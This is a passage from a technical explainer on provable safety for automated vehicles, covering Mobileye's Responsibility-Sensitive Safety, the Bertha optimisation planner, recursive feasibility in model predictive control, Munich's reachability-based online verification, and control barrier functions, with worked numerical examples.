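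Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what each driver may assume about everyone else. They also designed the rules to avoid needless caution. An automated car may merge even if the car behind has to slow down, provided that car has room to respond. They believe that requiring a gap large enough that nobody else has to adjust would block traffic in most societies. Their follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (2019), again presents RSS as compatible with agile driving and adapts it to driver-assistance systems that brake early on a human driver's behalf.

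Hasuo still lists permissiveness among the areas that need work. One proposal he cites lets the car swerve as well as brake, which makes a shorter gap safe. Another idea is to take indicators into account, since a driver who sees a car signalling has more reason to expect it to move over.

### Ice, slopes and bends

The braking values in the formula depend on the road as well as the car. Koopman and colleagues point out that tyres grip less on ice, that gravity works against the brakes on a downhill slope, and that a car in a bend uses part of its grip to turn. If 4 m/s² is the hardest the rear car in the example can brake on the flat, a 5% downhill slope raises its required gap from 83 m to about 97 m, even though the slope also reduces the front car's braking. Two cars on the same road may also have different grip. In snow, the front car may brake on a cleared tyre track while the rear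 car's wheels are on ice just beside it.

Koopman and colleagues calculated safe gaps for two cars at 25 m/s under a range of braking abilities. The smallest was 1.4 m, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with very poor grip. The largest was 727 m, for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. A vehicle that always kept the worst-case gap would be unusable on a dry summer day.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the vehicle's operating conditions into many small sets, such as dry and flat, or steep and icy. Engineers prove a safe gap for each set, and the vehicle switches between sets using weather data, maps and its own measurements. The proof holds whenever the vehicle has chosen the right set. The researchers concede that this might look like just moving the uncertainty elsewhere. It does confine the uncertainty to the choice of set, and engineers can estimate how often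 the vehicle chooses wrongly, but it doesn't help if the road changes during an emergency stop.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) offers another partial answer. It proves the following-distance rule in KeYmaera X, a program that checks each step of a proof about a moving system, and adds monitors that check during a drive whether the proof still applies. A monitor can detect that the front car has braked harder than the model allows, but by then the gap may already be too short.

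### Faulty measurements and hidden traffic

RSS relies on the positions and speeds that perception supplies. If the rear car in the example measures the front car's speed as 30 m/s when it is 27 m/s, it calculates a minimum safe gap that is 11 m too short. The proof doesn't cover this error because it assumes the measurements are correct.

Mobileye responds with redundancy. Its investor slides describe three components: a primary one that, for example, locates the lane; a guardian that checks the result; and a fallback that makes its own estimate if the guardian rejects the first. If each fails with probability at most *ε*, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of the order of *ε*². When each component is wrong once in 10,000 cases, the combined result is wrong at most about three times in 100 million. But independence is a strong assumption for components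 that sense the same road in the same weather. If heavy rain causes two of them to fail together, the calculation no longer holds.

An automated car leaving a side road beside a building can't see approaching traffic, and if it had to allow for a hidden car at any possible speed, it could never pull out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let it assume that hidden vehicles stay below a speed limit set for that place, and require it to approach slowly enough to be safe from any vehicle within the limit. By the same reasoning, it may assume that a child behind a parked car will not suddenly run out.

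On a motorway, the car in front may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary car. Even with braking of 10 m/s², a car at 30 m/s needs 45 m to stop, and many drivers follow more closely than that. RSS lets the following car assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that assumption is wrong, the following car may hit the stationary one although neither has broken a rule. The driver who swerved broke one but was not in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that such a crash may have no clearly responsible party.

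### Crashes that are someone else's fault

Under the model, a car can hit a pedestrian without being at fault. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian waits at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed, but it must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it still has room to stop. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and the car hits them, the car is not responsible.

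Most human drivers also pass crossings without slowing for everyone on the pavement, and city traffic would hardly move if every car slowed for them. Still, a careful driver might slow down for a child or someone who looks unsteady, which the basic rule does not require. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* claims that a car following RSS will never cause an accident, which is true only in the model's own sense of "cause".

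Some critics concluded that the model's real purpose was to protect manufacturers. According to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018), Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, rejected this. He said that the model answers basic questions such as what safety means, and that without such a model autonomous cars would "remain a science project". The fifth rule partly supports him, since under it a car that could have safely avoided a crash but did not is at fault even if someone else created the danger. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that no car can guarantee absolute safety by its own behaviour. It notes that another way to prove safety, computing everywhere other road users could go, also excludes actions for which the other party alone would be to blame.

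Mobileye no longer relies on blame alone. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) consider the average time between failures easy to understand but insufficient by itself. According to AEEmobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, Mobileye's approach requires a system to fail no more often than human drivers do and to take no unreasonable risks, with the developer stating openly which risks it considers unreasonable. In a 2025 talk covered by Driving Vision News, Shashua gave the example of a baby lying on the road, which is so rare that a system could get it wrong every time and still have a good average.

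Meeting the first requirement again depends on the statistical evidence that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid in their 2017 paper. They called attempts to guarantee safety that way "naive at best", although their target then was a thousand times stricter than matching human drivers.

### A standard for the assumptions

Much depends on what a car may assume about others, so engineers have tried to agree on the assumptions. IEEE, an engineering association, issued the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022 and has since amended it. The standard defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider when they build a safety model (IEEE, 2022). When one car follows another, the natural assumption to consider is how hard the car in front might brake.

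IEEE 2846 lists assumptions but leaves their values for developers to choose later. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* describes ways to find suitable values for a given type of road and situation. Two developers could therefore consider the same list of assumptions and still arrive at very different following distances. The standard does not provide the regulated values that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for, but it at least lets a reviewer ask every developer the same questions.

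### Proving a whole manoeuvre

RSS needs a separate rule, with its own proof, for each kind of driving situation, and there are a great many. Hasuo sees each rule as a pair: a condition that the car can check now, and a response that keeps it safe from then on. He and his colleagues turned this into a formal logic called dFHL, which extends a classic method for proving that computer programs are correct. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) gives its basic statement, which in slightly different notation reads:

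$$\{P\}\ \alpha\ \{Q\} : S$$

If *P* is true when the car starts the manoeuvre *α*, then the manoeuvre ends, *Q* is true when it ends, and *S* is true throughout. In the car-following case, *P* is that the gap is safe, *α* is braking after the response time, *Q* is that the car has stopped, and *S* is that it has not hit anything.

The advantage is that if one manoeuvre ends in the condition the next one needs at its start, their proofs combine into a proof for the whole sequence. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same logic to junctions.

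Goal-aware RSS, an extension by Hasuo and colleagues, also lets engineers prove that a car will get where it needs to go, which the original RSS does not attempt. Under the original rules, a car that has to stop at a particular point on the hard shoulder of a multi-lane road could keep a safe distance from everyone, brake whenever a gap got short, and still drive past the stopping point because it never found a chance to change lanes. Goal-aware RSS prevents this by working backwards. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that the method splits the task into stages, such as changing to lane 2, changing to lane 3 and stopping at the target. The method begins with the final stop and works out what must be true just before it, then does the same for each earlier lane change. This produces a condition that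 the car can check before it starts, and a list of when to cruise, brake or accelerate in each stage.

For a driverless car this is a useful thing to prove, because pulling over is a common fallback when something goes wrong.

### RSS around a learned planner

Nobody has proved that a complete ADS always follows RSS. Hasuo says this is because ADS software includes learned components that are too complex to analyse, and because the list of rules is far from complete. He suggests using RSS as a checker instead. An advanced planner drives while at least one RSS condition holds. When the car is about to violate them all, a decision module hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response. The module may hand control back once the situation is safe.

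The proof then covers the decision module and the simple controller, so the advanced planner can be rule-based, optimisation-based or learning-based. Engineers can also start with a short list of rules and add to it, because new rules don't invalidate the earlier proofs. In situations that no rule covers, the advanced planner operates without a proved safeguard.

Mobileye's current design divides the work in a similar way. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate learned models for sensing, planning and acting, with RSS supplying safety principles that the models do not have to learn. The company trains its driving policy by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which many simulated road users respond to one another. According to Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Shashua told investors that this can produce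 a billion hours of training overnight. The simulator uses the positions and movements of road users instead of realistic images, which makes it easier to include many rare and dangerous situations.

Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) describes a system that splits decision-making into a fast part and a slower part. The fast part makes reflex decisions and contains the formal safety layers. The slower part uses a model trained on images and language to interpret unusual scenes. It advises the planner, for example to drive more cautiously or to let others go first, but does not steer or produce trajectories.

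Schwiger illustrates the difference with a police officer who blocks a lane and signals the car to wait or take another route. The fast part keeps the car from hitting the officer, while the slow part interprets the signal. If the slow part fails, the car can obey every RSS rule and still ignore the instruction. Mobileye treats the slow part as not critical to safety, so it can leave such failures outside the safety proof. That is reasonable if the worst result is a delay, but less so if the officer is directing traffic away from a hazard that the sensors cannot detect.

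In March 2026, the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system for Level 4 vehicles, according to Mobileye (2026). By September, more than 60% of Germany's valid Level 4 testing permits were for vehicles with the company's driving system, according to German vehicle authority data reported by Mobileye (2026).

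## Mercedes-Benz's Bertha: driving by solving an optimisation problem

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules out dangerous actions but does not choose among the remaining trajectories. An optimisation-based planner can make that choice. In August 2013, a Mercedes-Benz S-Class with such a planner drove itself from Mannheim to Pforzheim in ordinary traffic. It followed the 103 km route that Bertha Benz took in 1888 on the first cross-country car journey, and the engineers named the car after her. *Making Bertha Drive* (Ziegler, Dang and colleagues, 2014) describes how it worked.

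Bertha had a detailed map, and cameras and radar similar to those of a production car. A behaviour module, built as a state machine like Boss's, turned traffic rules and detected objects into constraints. The trajectory planner then searched for the trajectory that minimised an objective function while meeting those constraints.

### The cost function

The planner minimised the sum of five costs over the length of the plan:

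$$J=\int_{t_0}^{t_0+T}\left(j_{\text{offs}}+j_{\text{vel}}+j_{\text{acc}}+j_{\text{jerk}}+j_{\text{yawr}}\right)dt$$

Here *x* is the car's position, each dot above it stands for a rate of change, *ψ* is the car's heading, and each *w* is a weight chosen by the engineers.

| Term | Formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Position | $w_{\text{offs}}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{left}}+d_{\text{right}})\right)^2$ | Leaving the middle of the driving corridor |
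| Speed | $w_{\text{vel}}\lVert v_{\text{des}}-\dot{x}\rVert^2$ | Departing from the desired speed and direction |
| Acceleration | $w_{\text{acc}}\lVert\ddot{x}\rVert^2$ | Hard braking, accelerating or cornering |
| Jerk | $w_{\text{jerk}}\lVert\dddot{x}\rVert^2$ | Sudden changes in acceleration |
| Yaw rate | $w_{\text{yawr}}\,\dot{\psi}^2$ | Turning quickly |

The distance to each edge of the corridor is positive when the car is to the left of that edge and negative when it is to the right. If the car is half a metre left of the middle of a 4 m corridor, the distances are −1.5 m to the left edge and 2.5 m to the right edge, and half their sum is the 0.5 m offset. Because every term is squared, a one-metre offset incurs four times the penalty of a half-metre offset.

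The position and speed terms pull the car towards the middle of its lane and the speed limit, and the other three smooth the ride. Nobody wrote rules for slowing in bends or cutting corners, but Ziegler's (2017) dissertation on the planner, *Optimale Trajektorienplanung für Automobile*, reports that the car did both because they reduced the total cost. Passengers found the result natural and comfortable.

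### The constraints

Weights express preferences, while constraints set limits that the planner must not cross, even if doing so would improve the objective value. Two of Bertha's constraints came from the car itself. The steering limits how tightly the path can curve, and tyre grip limits braking and cornering combined.

The other constraints came from the surroundings. The software represented the corridor's edges and every obstacle as polygons, and covered the car's outline with a row of equal circles. Each circle had to stay outside each polygon along the whole trajectory. For a moving vehicle, the software used a series of polygons, each applying only for the short period when it expected the vehicle to be there.

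The planner described the trajectory by 30 points a quarter of a second apart, covering a little over seven seconds, because a computer cannot search through every possible curve. The solver therefore had to choose 60 coordinates. With five circles on the car, each polygon added 145 inequalities that these coordinates had to satisfy. The solver started from a rough trajectory and improved it in steps, each time replacing the real problem with a simpler one that it could solve exactly.

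### Planning over a moving horizon

Bertha replaced each plan before reaching its end. As the car moved, its sensors detected new parts of the road, and the planner made a new plan of the same length from a later starting point. Control engineers call this model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller uses a model to predict the vehicle's motion a short way ahead, optimises that motion and carries out only the first part.

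The car keeps moving while it computes a new plan, so Ziegler assumed a maximum computing time. If that is half a second, the car follows the old plan for that half-second, and the new plan keeps the old plan's points at 0, 0.25 and 0.5 seconds. Three points fix a position, a speed and an acceleration, so the steering does not jump when the car switches plans.

### Following a cyclist or passing

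A small example shows how much depends on the weights. A car travels at its desired speed of 10 m/s, and a cyclist 12 m ahead is riding at 5 m/s. The corridor is wide enough to pass, and nothing is coming the other way. Consider two seven-second plans:

- **Follow:** brake at 2.5 m/s² for two seconds, then stay behind the cyclist at 5 m/s.
- **Pass:** keep going at 10 m/s, move 2 m to the left over two seconds, stay there for three and move back over two.

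Leaving out jerk and yaw rate, the costs before weighting are:

| Term | Follow | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 18.1 |
| Speed | 141.7 | 5.3 |
| Acceleration | 12.5 | 16.0 |

Passing incurs a small speed penalty because moving sideways departs from the desired direction. With weights of 1 on speed and acceleration, following the cyclist has a total penalty of 154. If the weight on position is 5, passing has a lower total of 112, so the car passes. If the weight is 10, the total for passing rises to 203, and the car stays behind. The decision changes at a weight of about 7.3, which has no meaning in traffic law or physics.

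The length of the plan also affects the choice, because each extra second behind the cyclist adds 25 to the cost of following and nothing to the cost of passing. With the weight at 10, a nine-second plan would again give passing a slightly lower cost than following.

### Left or right

Bertha's solver could not compare two finished plans, as the example does, because it only improved the trajectory it started from. If an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, a trajectory on its left can reach the right side only by passing through the obstacle, which increases the violation of the collision constraint before reducing it. A solver that looks for nearby improvements will not move the trajectory across. In *Trajektorienplanung*, Bender and Stiller give overtaking against oncoming traffic as a case where the better solution may be far from the starting point.

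The solver can also get stuck on a trajectory that breaks the constraints. Ziegler shows a trajectory that runs into two obstacles at once, where moving it away from either obstacle pushes it further into the other.

The behaviour module therefore made the choice before the solver started. For static obstacles it worked as follows:

1. Treat each detected obstacle point as a node in a network, and add one node for each edge of the corridor.
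2. Link two nodes if the gap between them is too narrow for the car.
3. Find the smallest number of obstacle nodes to remove so that no chain of links joins the left edge to the right edge.
4. If that number is zero, there is a way through. The software assigns each obstacle to one edge and extends its polygon outwards, which closes off the wrong side.
5. Otherwise the road is blocked, and the software places a stop line.

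Suppose the corridor is 6 m wide, a parked van fills the right-hand 2.2 m, and the car needs 2.5 m. The van's points link to the right edge but not to the left, so the car passes on the left. If there were also a post 2 m to the left of the van, the links would run from edge to edge and the car would stop.

Another rule covered narrow passages with oncoming traffic. The car went first only if the software predicted that the car would reach the passage first with time to spare. The software was slow to reverse this decision, so that the car would not keep switching between going and waiting. If the other vehicle was to go first, the constraints kept the car out of the passage until that vehicle had cleared it.

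Ziegler, Bender and colleagues (2014) say in *Trajectory planning for Bertha* that they designed the constraints so that the solver would converge to a single, global optimum, but that optimum is global only within the option the rules had already picked. Bertha was therefore a hybrid, much like Palatti's overtaking car. Hu and colleagues consider it ideal to choose the option and optimise the trajectory together, but note that developers still widely apply simple rules first because the combined problem is slow to solve.

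### What happened on the drive

The team split the route into six stretches and drove each several times, so that no safety driver had to concentrate for more than 45 minutes. About 54 km of the route ran through built-up areas, with 155 traffic lights and 18 roundabouts. The safety driver never had to intervene suddenly.

On the first drive, however, the car twice stopped behind an obstacle, first roadworks and then a double-parked delivery van, and could not continue until the operator helped. The engineers had forbidden the car to go more than one metre into the oncoming lane, and there was no way past within that limit. Waiting was the best plan that satisfied the planner's constraints. Anyone who knew about the limit could see why the car had stopped, but a driverless taxi would have needed someone to come and help.

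By the formula for event-free miles, 103 km without a sudden intervention shows only that such interventions happen less often than about once every 34 km. Ziegler and colleagues called the car's behaviour "far inferior to the performance level of an attentive human driver", and some passengers compared it to a learner driver's. The researchers wanted better recognition of traffic lights and better predictions of what other road users would do.

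### Testing the safety argument

The safety argument for an optimisation-based planner is that its constraints explicitly define what the car must not do, and the car follows only plans that satisfy all of them. This argument does not depend on trusting the solver, because it is easy to check whether a given trajectory touches a polygon, even though finding a good trajectory is hard.

The argument is weaker when a prediction is wrong. Bertha's software assumed that other vehicles would follow their lane and stay the same distance from its right-hand edge. If a driver cuts a corner, the car is outside the polygon drawn for it, and a plan can satisfy every constraint and still lead to a crash. In Feudenheim, a district of Mannheim, the perception software mistook a slow cyclist for a static obstacle. A similar error had led Talos to collide with Skynet, but here it only produced an unnecessary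 stop line.

Some planners also soften their constraints. A solver with hard constraints has no valid plan to return when no trajectory satisfies all of them, so engineers often allow violations but penalise them heavily. The penalty then becomes another term in the objective function, which the planner can trade against the others. In the cyclist example with a position weight of 5, the objective function is 42 units lower for passing than for following. If the penalty is 1,000 for each second at one metre too close, and rises with the square of the shortfall, passing 20 cm too close for a second adds only 40, so the planner will accept it. A larger penalty reduces the shortfall the planner will accept but does not eliminate it.

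If the solver takes longer than the assumed maximum, the car has already driven past the point where the new plan was meant to begin. At 50 km/h, it covers 7 m in half a second. Stopping the solver early does not help if its unfinished trajectory still breaks a constraint. The car can keep following the old plan, but that plan does not reflect anything the sensors have detected since it was computed.

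The S-Class's standard emergency braking stayed active underneath Bertha's planner, so the planner did not have to handle emergency stops. The planner handled ordinary stops poorly. Ziegler shows that, with a stop line ahead, a simplified version of the cost function makes the car slow down at once and creep towards the line without coming to a stop before the plan ends. The team instead made the production cruise control react as if a stationary vehicle were at the line.

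### Plans that lead to a dead end

A plan can satisfy every constraint and still leave the car with no acceptable next plan. For example, suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s can brake at 5 m/s² and plans only one second ahead. A plan that keeps this speed and ends 5 m before a wall avoids a collision within that second, but the car then needs 22.5 m to stop and has only 5 m.

A planner has recursive feasibility if, once it has found one feasible plan, it can always find another. *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that MPC does not automatically have this property, because the plan is usually shorter than the task. The standard remedy is a terminal constraint, which requires each plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.

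For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at position *s*<sub>obs</sub>, a simple terminal constraint on its final position *s* and speed *v*, with braking *b*, is

$$s+\frac{v^2}{2b}\le s_{\text{obs}}$$

The left side is the point where the car would stop if it braked from the end of the plan. If the obstacle is at 60 m and the car can brake at 5 m/s², a plan may end at 40 m with a speed of 10 m/s, because the car would stop at 50 m. It may not end there at 15 m/s, because the car would not stop until 62.5 m.

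The proof resembles the one for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety:

1. The current plan satisfies all constraints and ends in a safe state.
2. The car carries out the first step.
3. The rest of the plan still satisfies the constraints. Add one step of braking to the end of it. Braking leaves the stopping point where it was, so the longer plan also ends in a safe state.
4. The next problem therefore has at least one solution. The solver may find a cheaper one, and the argument starts again.

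This also helps when the solver finishes late, because the car always has a complete plan that ends in a stop. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) uses a version of the idea for motorway driving. Its planner requires only that the car could still brake to a safe stop after the plan ends, because requiring every plan to end at a standstill would make the car very slow.

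Bertha's planner put no such condition on the end of the trajectory. Its seven-second plan gave it time to react to most things that came into view, which helps in practice but does not prove that the car is safe.

For more complicated vehicles and surroundings, the safe set is much harder to find than a stopping point. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) calls such sets extremely challenging to compute in general, and engineers often use approximations instead. They may then soften the terminal constraint to keep the solver running. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) warns that this removes the guarantee, because the car may leave the safe set and later violate an important constraint.

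Even an exact set relies on the model. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that recursive feasibility assumes that predictions and new measurements agree with the real system. If the obstacle in the example turns out to be at 48 m instead of 60 m, the plan that stops at 50 m is no longer safe, and the proof doesn't guarantee that another safe plan exists.

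### Planning for more than one future

Bertha's planner treated its forecasts as fixed. A planner that commits to the most likely forecast has no fallback when something else happens, and it may switch back and forth as the probabilities change. *CoPlanner* (2025) finds this fault in many systems that combine prediction and planning.

Taş, Hauser and Stiller (2018), in *Decision-Time Postponing Motion Planning for Combinatorial Uncertain Maneuvering*, proposed delaying the choice of manoeuvre while the situation is unclear. Many recent planners do this by optimising several trajectories at once, one for each possible future *k*, and making them share their first part. In a simple form, with *p<sub>k</sub>* as the probability of each future:

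$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_k p_k\,J(x^k,u^k)\qquad\text{where}\quad u^1_t=u^2_t=\dots\ \text{ for } t<t_b$$

The commands *u* must be identical in every branch until *t<sub>b</sub>*, the predicted time at which it becomes clear which future is happening. For example, a parked van might pull out ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s, and it may take one second to become clear whether it will. If the car can brake at 5 m/s², it needs 20 m of clear road: 10 m for the shared second and 10 m to stop. As long as each branch has to be collision-free, the car needs the 20 m whether the chance of the van pulling out is 50% or 1%. The probability affects only how much comfort and time the planner will give up in advance. *CogDrive* (2025) similarly uses an emergency branch that covers all the predicted behaviours and a normal branch that follows the most consistent one.

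The futures also depend on what the car does. A driver in the next lane may make room if the car starts to merge, and a planner that ignores this may wait for a gap that never opens. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes both kinds of planner. The non-reactive version assumes that the other driver carries on roughly as before, and the reactive version uses a model of how that driver responds. Three possible responses at each of five steps give 243 futures, so the tree branches only in the early steps and then follows a single prediction. The reactive version can merge more readily, but if the model wrongly predicts that a driver will yield, the car merges without enough room.

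Some planners now include discrete choices in the optimisation. In *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), each point in the tree holds the car's lane, its yes-or-no decisions and its current beliefs about the other drivers, so the planner chooses the manoeuvre and the trajectory in one calculation. In *Safe Autonomous Lane Changing*, Lu, Lin and Tian (2025) consider this type of problem often too slow to solve in a control loop that runs in milliseconds. Their planner defines a simple region of free space that changes over time and optimises inside it, which is closer to what Bertha did. It penalises being near other vehicles but keeps collision avoidance as a hard constraint. They tested it only in simulation.

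A guarantee that covers other drivers still needs assumptions about them. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a planner that learns during the drive how sharply nearby drivers tend to steer and brake, and works out where they could go. The paper proves recursive feasibility on the assumption that nobody drives in an extremely irrational or deliberately hostile way beyond the planning horizon. For continuous replanning, the proof also requires the estimate of where the others could go to stay unchanged for longer than one planning horizon. A driver who suddenly becomes more aggressive could break that condition. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), most planners of this kind also do not explicitly assess what might be hidden from view, so they may have no branch for a child behind the delivery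 van.

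## The Munich online verification method: proving an escape before each move

A planner that prepares for several possible futures can still encounter one it did not consider. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich therefore compute every position that other road users could reach while obeying physics and traffic law. The car carries out a planned move only if it already has an escape that avoids all those positions. Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. Pek's doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), gives the details.

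The idea of checking plans during the drive predates the Munich method. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes test drives at Carnegie Mellon. But a check that only rejects plans can leave the car with none to follow, so the Munich method adds an escape plan.

### Where the others could be

A reachable set contains every state that a system could be in at a given time. In slightly simplified notation,

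$$R(t)=\{\,\chi(t;x_0,u)\ :\ x_0\in X_0,\ \ u(\tau)\in U\ \text{ for } 0\le\tau\le t\,\}$$

Here *χ* is the state at time *t* of a road user who starts in state *x*<sub>0</sub> and accelerates according to *u*. The set *X*<sub>0</sub> contains every starting state that fits the measurements, allowing for sensor error, and *U* contains every acceleration the road user is capable of. Computing the exact set for a car takes too long, so the software uses a simpler model whose set is certain to contain the exact one. Any path the autonomous vehicle takes that avoids the larger set therefore avoids the exact set too.

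Set-based prediction applies this to everyone nearby and then removes illegal movements. Pek took the rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. For example, drivers may not reverse along a lane or change into a lane running the other way, and they must keep a safe distance from the automated car. The rules allow for some ordinary misbehaviour, such as driving 20% over the speed limit. When someone breaks a rule, the group's prediction tool, CommonRoad's *SPOT*, stops applying it to that person, and the region they might occupy grows.

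### From a proposal to an escape

The check runs in every planning cycle:

1. A planner of any kind proposes a trajectory.
2. The software looks for the last point on the trajectory from which the car could still escape.
3. It plans a fail-safe trajectory from that point. This trajectory brakes or swerves, avoids every predicted region, and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely. The car might be standing in a suitable place, or following another vehicle at a safe distance.
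4. If the software finds an escape in time, the car stores it together with the part of the proposal that leads up to it, and starts driving that part.
5. If not, the car keeps to what it stored in the previous cycle, including the escape.

In normal driving, a new escape manoeuvre replaces the stored one before the car needs to use it. If a computer fault occurs, the controller can still follow the stored manoeuvre without a new plan.

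Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a zebra crossing, and a pedestrian is walking straight towards the road at 1 m/s. The car plans every 0.6 seconds and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 m to stop, or 16 m if it drives on for one more cycle before braking. Driving on and then braking would stop it 9 m short of the crossing from 25 m away, and 3 m short from 19 m away, so in both cases the car may continue, whatever the pedestrian does.

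At 13 m, driving on for another cycle would leave too little room to stop, so the car may continue only if it can get past before the pedestrian could arrive. A car 5 m long needs 1.8 seconds to do that.

To bound the pedestrian's movement, Koschi, Pek and colleagues, in *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, use a default acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s² and a top speed of 2 m/s. Along a line, a pedestrian with position *s*<sub>0</sub> and speed *v*<sub>0</sub> will be somewhere in the interval

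$$\left[\,s_0+v_0t-\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}t^2,\ \ s_0+v_0t+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max}t^2\,\right]$$

until the speed limit takes effect, which in this case is after 1.67 seconds.

| Time | Distance the pedestrian may have covered |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.43 to 0.58 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.70 to 1.30 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.83 to 2.18 m |
| 1.8 s | 0.83 to 2.77 m |

If the pedestrian is 2.1 m from the car's path, they could enter it in as little as 1.46 seconds, before the car has passed. The software therefore rejects the proposal, and the car follows the escape it stored one cycle earlier, braking at once and stopping 3 m short. A planner that predicted the pedestrian would keep walking at 1 m/s would have driven on, because at that speed they would take 2.1 seconds to reach the path. If the pedestrian were 3 m away, they would need at least 1.92 seconds, and the car could go first.

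### The induction, and why it covers any planner

The proof shows that a car with a valid escape in one cycle also has one in the next:

1. The car starts at a standstill in a safe place. Its first escape is to stay there.
2. Assume that it has a valid escape at the start of some cycle.
3. If the software verifies the new proposal, the car drives the opening part, which avoids every predicted region, and now has the new escape.
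4. If the software does not verify it, the car follows the old escape. This is still valid, because the earlier prediction already included everything the others could lawfully have done since.
5. Either way, the next cycle begins with a valid escape.

The argument has the same structure as the one for recursive feasibility but places no conditions on the planner. The guarantee therefore covers a learned planner as fully as a rule-based one, as it does with Hasuo's checker for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Developers can retrain the planner without redoing the proof, and Pek argues that only the safety layer would need certification.

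Pek tried the method with a planner trained by reinforcement learning. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to a language model that makes driving decisions. The check uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to rule out actions that would break traffic rules, and the full reachable sets to rule out collisions. *SanDRA* computes fail-safe solutions in parallel.

### What the experiments found

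The Munich group first tested the method in a BMW 7 Series on a closed track. They wrote a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side, and they put a foam car in its way. In one run, which Pek and Althoff describe in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, the BMW sped up to about 10 m/s, switched to its escape after seven seconds and stopped directly in front of the foam car. In other runs, the BMW swerved around a simulated car that cut in and braked, or a foam pedestrian that entered the lane with simulated movements. The checks took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three runs reported in detail.

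The car stayed safe in all 127 drives. Even if the drives were all alike, the formula for event-free miles would only put the failure rate below about 2.4% per drive. The drives are better evidence that a real car can follow the escapes, some of which involved hard swerves.

Staging dense traffic would have been too dangerous, so the group recorded three scenes in the Munich area and ran the method on the recordings. The other road users therefore could not react to the simulated car.

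- **Left turn:** The car had to cross the path of oncoming vehicles and a cyclist. For about three seconds the software could not rule out a collision, and the escapes had the car stop before the junction. Once the cyclist had passed, the software verified the turn, and the car went ahead of the oncoming traffic.
- **Lane change:** The car began moving in front of a vehicle that might have accelerated. Its first escape led back into the original lane, but a gap remained and it never used an escape.
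- **Jaywalker:** A pedestrian looking at a phone walked into the road. The car followed its escape, slowed down and let the pedestrian cross.

Pek repeated the left turn and the jaywalker scene with three planners, one of which ignored all other traffic. None caused a collision. With the planner that ignored traffic, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² at the junction, and in the jaywalker scene it kept alternating between the planner's proposals and the escapes. It averaged 6.4 m/s there, compared with 6.1 m/s with the ordinary planner. Under the stated assumptions, the guarantee keeps the car safe even with a bad planner, but it does not ensure a comfortable ride.

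The computation took 177 milliseconds on average in the three scenes, not counting the time to prepare the input data. That fits into the 600-millisecond cycle but would be too slow for a planner that updates 20 times a second. Computing time also grows with the number of road users. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore start with a quick, cautious answer and refine it if time remains. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) uses a neural network in the reachability check, so a proof would also need a limit on the network's error.

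### Control barrier functions

The Munich method accepts a proposal or replaces it with an escape. A control barrier function can instead correct each command by as little as necessary. Engineers choose a function *h* of the car's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a system that moves according to *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*, *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the defining inequality:

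$$\sup_{u\in U}\ \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+B(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

The left side is the fastest rate at which any available command could increase *h*. The function *α* is continuous and strictly increasing, with *α*(0) = 0. When the inequality holds, some command keeps *h* from falling too quickly, and at the edge of the safe set some command keeps it from falling at all. A filter replaces the planner's command with the nearest one that meets this condition, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there.

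For the car approaching the crossing, with distance *d*, speed *v* and braking *b*, a suitable choice is *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*), the distance left over after braking to a stop. With *α*(*h*) = *αh*, the condition limits the acceleration to

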